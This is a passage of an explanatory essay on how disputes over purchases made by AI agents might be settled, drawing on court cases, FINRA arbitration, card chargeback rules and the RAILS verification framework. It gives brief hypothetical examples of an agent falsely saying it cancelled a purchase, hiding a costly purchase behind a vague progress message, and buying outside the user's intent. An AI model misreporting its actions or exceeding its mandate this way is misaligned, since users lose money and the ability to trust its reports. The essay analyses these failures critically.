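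The other draft deals with deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. It is relevant here because anyone can fabricate a screenshot of a prompt that includes a 2,000-franc limit.

### What courts have decided about agents

No court appears to have published a ruling on a principal's claim that an AI agent misread an instruction. The most important US appeal on AI agents so far, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about whether a website can keep them out.

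Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops in a user's own Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon complained the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 the district court barred the assistant from the site, reasoning that the users' permission didn't matter without Amazon's. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling that decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to agents.

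On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction against Perplexity's Comet agent, holding that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue one of first impression, meaning that no court had settled it before. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives directions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never do. The court was also reluctant to stretch a criminal statute in a way that could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

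Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. A district judge has since trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about the iPhone and iPad assistant proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

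A merchant might cite the August ruling against a user who disowns an order, since the court treated the software's activity on the site as the user's. But visiting a website isn't the same as agreeing to a contract, so the user could still argue that the agent had no authority to buy a particular item. The ruling also doesn't settle how the user and Perplexity should divide the loss from a mistake. And because the court limited its decision to the record, a court could rule differently on an agent that contacts shops from its provider's servers.

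An older case from Singapore comes closer to the question of intent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them, arguing that they were a mistake and that B2C2, the trader on the other side, must have known it. Since programs know nothing, the Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and believed, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He hadn't been trying to exploit such a mistake, and Quoine lost.

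That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as the court emphasised. It is less useful for an agent built on a language model, because no engineer at Tasklet had Davos sponsorships in mind. A court would learn more from the instructions and information the agent had that night.

### Unauthorised trades in arbitration

Arbitrators have long decided a similar question about human agents. When a stockbroker buys shares for a customer and the price falls, the customer may say they never ordered the purchase. US brokers' agreements usually send these disputes to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which also regulates the brokers.

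FINRA's rules on broker discretion make a distinction that would be useful for AI agents. If a customer orders 100 shares of a named company, the broker may choose the time and price that day. To choose the company, the quantity, or whether to buy or sell, the broker needs the customer's written permission beforehand. By that standard, an agent that finds its own deals overnight has discretion for which a broker would need written permission. Even after giving permission, the customer can still complain that the broker traded excessively or made unsuitable purchases.

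Arbitrators typically see several kinds of evidence about the order:

- The broker's order record must include the terms, the account and the time, and must mark trades in which the broker used discretion. The broker's side writes this record, so it has the same weakness as a provider's log.
- Phone company records can show whether a call took place at the time the broker claims, though not what anyone said.
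- Recordings are better, where they exist. EU rules require investment firms to record calls about client orders and keep them for at least five years, while most US brokers have no general duty to record.
- The customer's earlier trades can make the disputed one look more or less likely.

FINRA also publishes lists of documents that each side should normally hand over without arguing about relevance. The broker's list includes notes and recordings of conversations about the account, and the customer's includes diary entries about the trades. Similar lists for disputes about AI agents would save time. The provider would produce the conversation, settings and tool calls, and the user would produce any messages to friends or colleagues about the task.

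Brokerage customers receive a confirmation of each trade and regular account statements, which ask them to report errors promptly. If they don't object, the broker will argue that they ratified the trade. In *Modern Settings v. Prudential-Bache* (1991), a federal appeals court enforced a clause requiring customers to object in writing within days. But it recognised that a broker can't always rely on such a clause, for example if its own assurances caused the delay.

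The same exception should apply to an AI agent that replies to a complaint with "don't worry, I've cancelled it" when it hasn't. A confirmation also has to be clear enough to prompt an objection, as "Bought 500 shares at $20" is. A user who reads "I've made progress on your Davos plans" wouldn't learn that he now owes 24,000 francs.

FINRA publishes its arbitration awards, but they are a poor guide to how arbitrators weigh this evidence. An award typically lists the allegations, the sum claimed and the sum awarded. Customers often allege unauthorised trading along with other wrongs, so a reader can't tell how much of the sum was for each. Arbitrators have to explain their decision only if both sides ask them to. Courts can overturn an award on only a few grounds, such as corruption, and not for an ordinary mistake about what the customer ordered. If disputes about AI agents are arbitrated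 under similar rules, arbitrators could decide thousands of them without users or providers learning what counts as a reasonable reading of an instruction.

### Evidence an arbitrator can check alone

US arbitrators can summon outsiders to a hearing, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether arbitrators can make outsiders hand over documents beforehand. It would therefore help if the parties preserved evidence that a reviewer could check without anyone's cooperation. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a bundle of evidence for each message between agents at different organisations. The bundle contains the sender's signature, proof that a log included the message and, where the chosen policy requires them, evidence of the sender's authority and a receipt signed by the recipient.

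A program accepts the bundle only if every required check succeeds. A log entry on the sender's system isn't enough to show that anyone received the message. In the Davos case, this rule would distinguish what the agent sent from what the businessman received.

Alshammari and Bahsi tested a prototype on 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented healthcare cases, and in a separate test it rejected all 17 faulty cases. The result is encouraging but limited, because the same administration controlled both the log's keys and those of the supposedly outside witness. Alshammari and Bahsi also state that acceptance doesn't show that an agent's decision was right.

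### Arbitrators assisted by AI

Arbitrators already use AI tools for research and summaries. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association went further and launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to decide on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award.

Small disputes over agents' purchases would be natural candidates for having a model draft the award and a human review it, because the evidence is mostly text and a human's time can cost more than the purchase. Construction claims are easier in one respect, since they usually have a detailed contract and a history of similar awards, which a dispute over "get me to Davos" lacks. The model drafting the award could also misread the request in the same way the agent did, so the human should read the original request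 before seeing the draft.

### A chargeback on the wrong charger

Most people who regret a purchase by an agent will probably start by asking their card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the network's rules. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a purchase where those rules fall short. A user who needs a 100-watt laptop charger asks a shopping agent to buy a replacement for no more than $60. The agent buys the 65-watt version for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers what the agent ordered.

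A dispute would normally proceed like this:

1. The user complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank chooses a dispute category.
2. The network passes the dispute to the shop's bank, and the shop either accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery.
3. If the two banks still disagree, either can ask the network to decide on the documents, and the loser usually pays the network's fees.

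The agent's provider takes no part unless it sold the charger itself, so the bank may never see the log or the original request.

"Fraud" is the wrong category for this dispute, since Visa and Mastercard use it for purchases that the cardholder didn't authorise, typically because a thief had the card details. Here the user gave the agent a card and signed limits, and the purchase met those limits. The shop could prove this with a record such as Verifiable Intent. Since 2023, shops have also been able to answer some Visa fraud claims by pointing to two earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the same device and delivery address. Those matches are decent evidence that the same customer was involved, but they don't show whether the wattage was right.

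"Not as described" doesn't fit either, because the test compares the goods with the seller's description, and the shop delivered the 65-watt charger it advertised. If its page had wrongly listed the charger as 100 watts, the user would have a good claim, but the shop would be at fault because the agent would have read the page correctly.

The user might do better under the rules on returns. If the shop's policy allows a return and the shop refuses to refund the $45, the bank can dispute the charge on that ground. For a charger, sending it back may be the best remedy, but returns don't help with a non-refundable flight or a hotel room for a night that has already passed.

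Legal protection has a similar gap when an agent buys something its principal didn't want. Under section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act, a credit card company can share a seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. A seller who delivers what the agent ordered has neither misrepresented the item nor breached the contract, so section 75 would not make the card company liable.

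De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan conclude that dispute rules cover failures by the seller but not by the agent. They work for a company that is developing a product to fill this gap, but their conclusion is consistent with how the usual dispute categories apply to the charger example. They go too far in suggesting that nobody could dispute such a payment, because a user can still argue that they never authorised that particular purchase. Card networks also revise their rules regularly and could add a category for agent errors.

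A new category would help users but could be unfair to shops, which usually bear the loss when a chargeback succeeds. The shop did nothing wrong here and couldn't have known about the 100 watts. Billing the agent's provider would be fairer, but the provider would first have to agree to the network's rules. American Express has at least named agent error in its promise to cardholders.

### Clearing a purchase before the payment is final

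De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that a neutral system should check whether an agent did its job before anyone settles the payment. RAILS starts by turning the request into an "obligation", a signed document that lists the task, the limits, the conditions for success and the evidence required. In the charger example, the obligation includes the 100-watt requirement that was missing from the payment credential.

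RAILS then grades each piece of evidence by who or what stands behind it. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

- the agent's own unsigned report
- a report the agent has signed, which shows who wrote it but not that it is true
- a signed statement from an outside witness, or a receipt from a system with no interest in the result (neither ranks above the other)
- a record made in secured hardware that vouches for it
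- a mathematical proof

The obligation sets a minimum grade, called the floor. Several verifiers, which can be simple programs, language models or people, each give a verdict and declare the evidence they used. A verifier's vote has the weight

reliability × 1 if all its evidence meets the floor, or × 0 if any of it doesn't

In the charger case, a language model reads the agent's claim that the charger matches the request and votes to pass it. The model declares that it relied on that claim, so its vote has no weight. Another verifier compares the 65 watts in the manufacturer's specification with the 100 watts in the obligation and votes to fail it. RAILS finds that the agent was allowed to pay but didn't do the job, and tells the payment network to hold or reverse the payment if it can.

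The result is provisional until the evidence meets the required minimum, the combined confidence is high enough, no serious conflict between verifiers remains, and the time for appeals has passed. More checks apply when the stakes are higher, so a cheap purchase might get one automatic check and a large one might get a human reviewer.

This works well when an agent is told to buy a 100-watt charger and buys a 65-watt one, and it keeps a self-serving report from deciding the outcome. But the voting rule needs more work. In the charger example, one verifier confirms that the shop received payment and shipped the unit, while another finds the wrong wattage. If both votes count towards whether the agent did its job, a simple majority rule could produce a tie, although one broken condition should be enough to fail the purchase.

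### What the minimum grade doesn't guarantee

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan claim that RAILS is "sound". They write this as

Emit(S) ⇒ cls(B) ⪰ φ

If the system issues a settlement instruction S, the grade of the supporting evidence B is at least the floor φ. The paper acknowledges that the proof is immediate, because the rules forbid any other result. The proof also assumes that verifiers honestly declare their evidence and that somebody has graded each item correctly.

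Tests of RAILS mainly confirm that the software follows its rules. In about 1.23 million simulated events under attack, it never settled on evidence below the evidence floor. Another test used 180 invented cases in which the agent's own word was sometimes the only evidence. In those cases, nine language models working alone approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work, while RAILS approved none. But a system can achieve that by refusing every unsupported claim, including the honest ones. In a simulation where the floor rose with the amount at stake, RAILS approved 40.7% of the work, compared with none under a fixed high floor.

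None of this shows that the obligation matches what the user meant. Suppose the agent writes "model-X USB-C charger, at most $60" and leaves out the wattage. The manufacturer's specification and the shop's receipt are still excellent evidence that the agent bought what the obligation required. RAILS would clear the purchase, and its soundness claim would still be true, but the user would have a charger that is too weak. Requiring stronger evidence wouldn't help, since even a mathematical proof would only show that the purchase matched the obligation as the agent wrote it.

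An appeal wouldn't help much either. It lets a party bring new evidence, but nobody can change the obligation after the parties sign it, so the verifiers would compare that evidence with the same faulty text. If 60 of every 100 departures began when the agent drafted the obligation, a perfect version of RAILS could catch only the other 40. It might also leave the principals in the 60 cases worse off, because the provider would hold a signed, final finding that its agent had done the job.

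De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan admit that their guarantee does not cover turning intent into an obligation, and they rely on the user to review the text before signing. The user then faces the same problem as with a mandate the agent drafted. RAILS calls for closer checks when a request is ambiguous, but an agent can make a vague request look precise by confidently writing down the wrong thing.

Like a signed log, RAILS can miss events that nobody recorded. The obligation can require particular records, but somebody has to know in advance which ones will matter.

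A court or arbitrator could reasonably accept a RAILS decision as evidence that a purchase matched its signed terms. If the user says the terms were wrong, the court or arbitrator should consult the original conversation. RAILS would be more useful for claims that an agent departed from the user's intent if it stored the user's own words with the terms and had a person or an unrelated model compare the two before the user signed.
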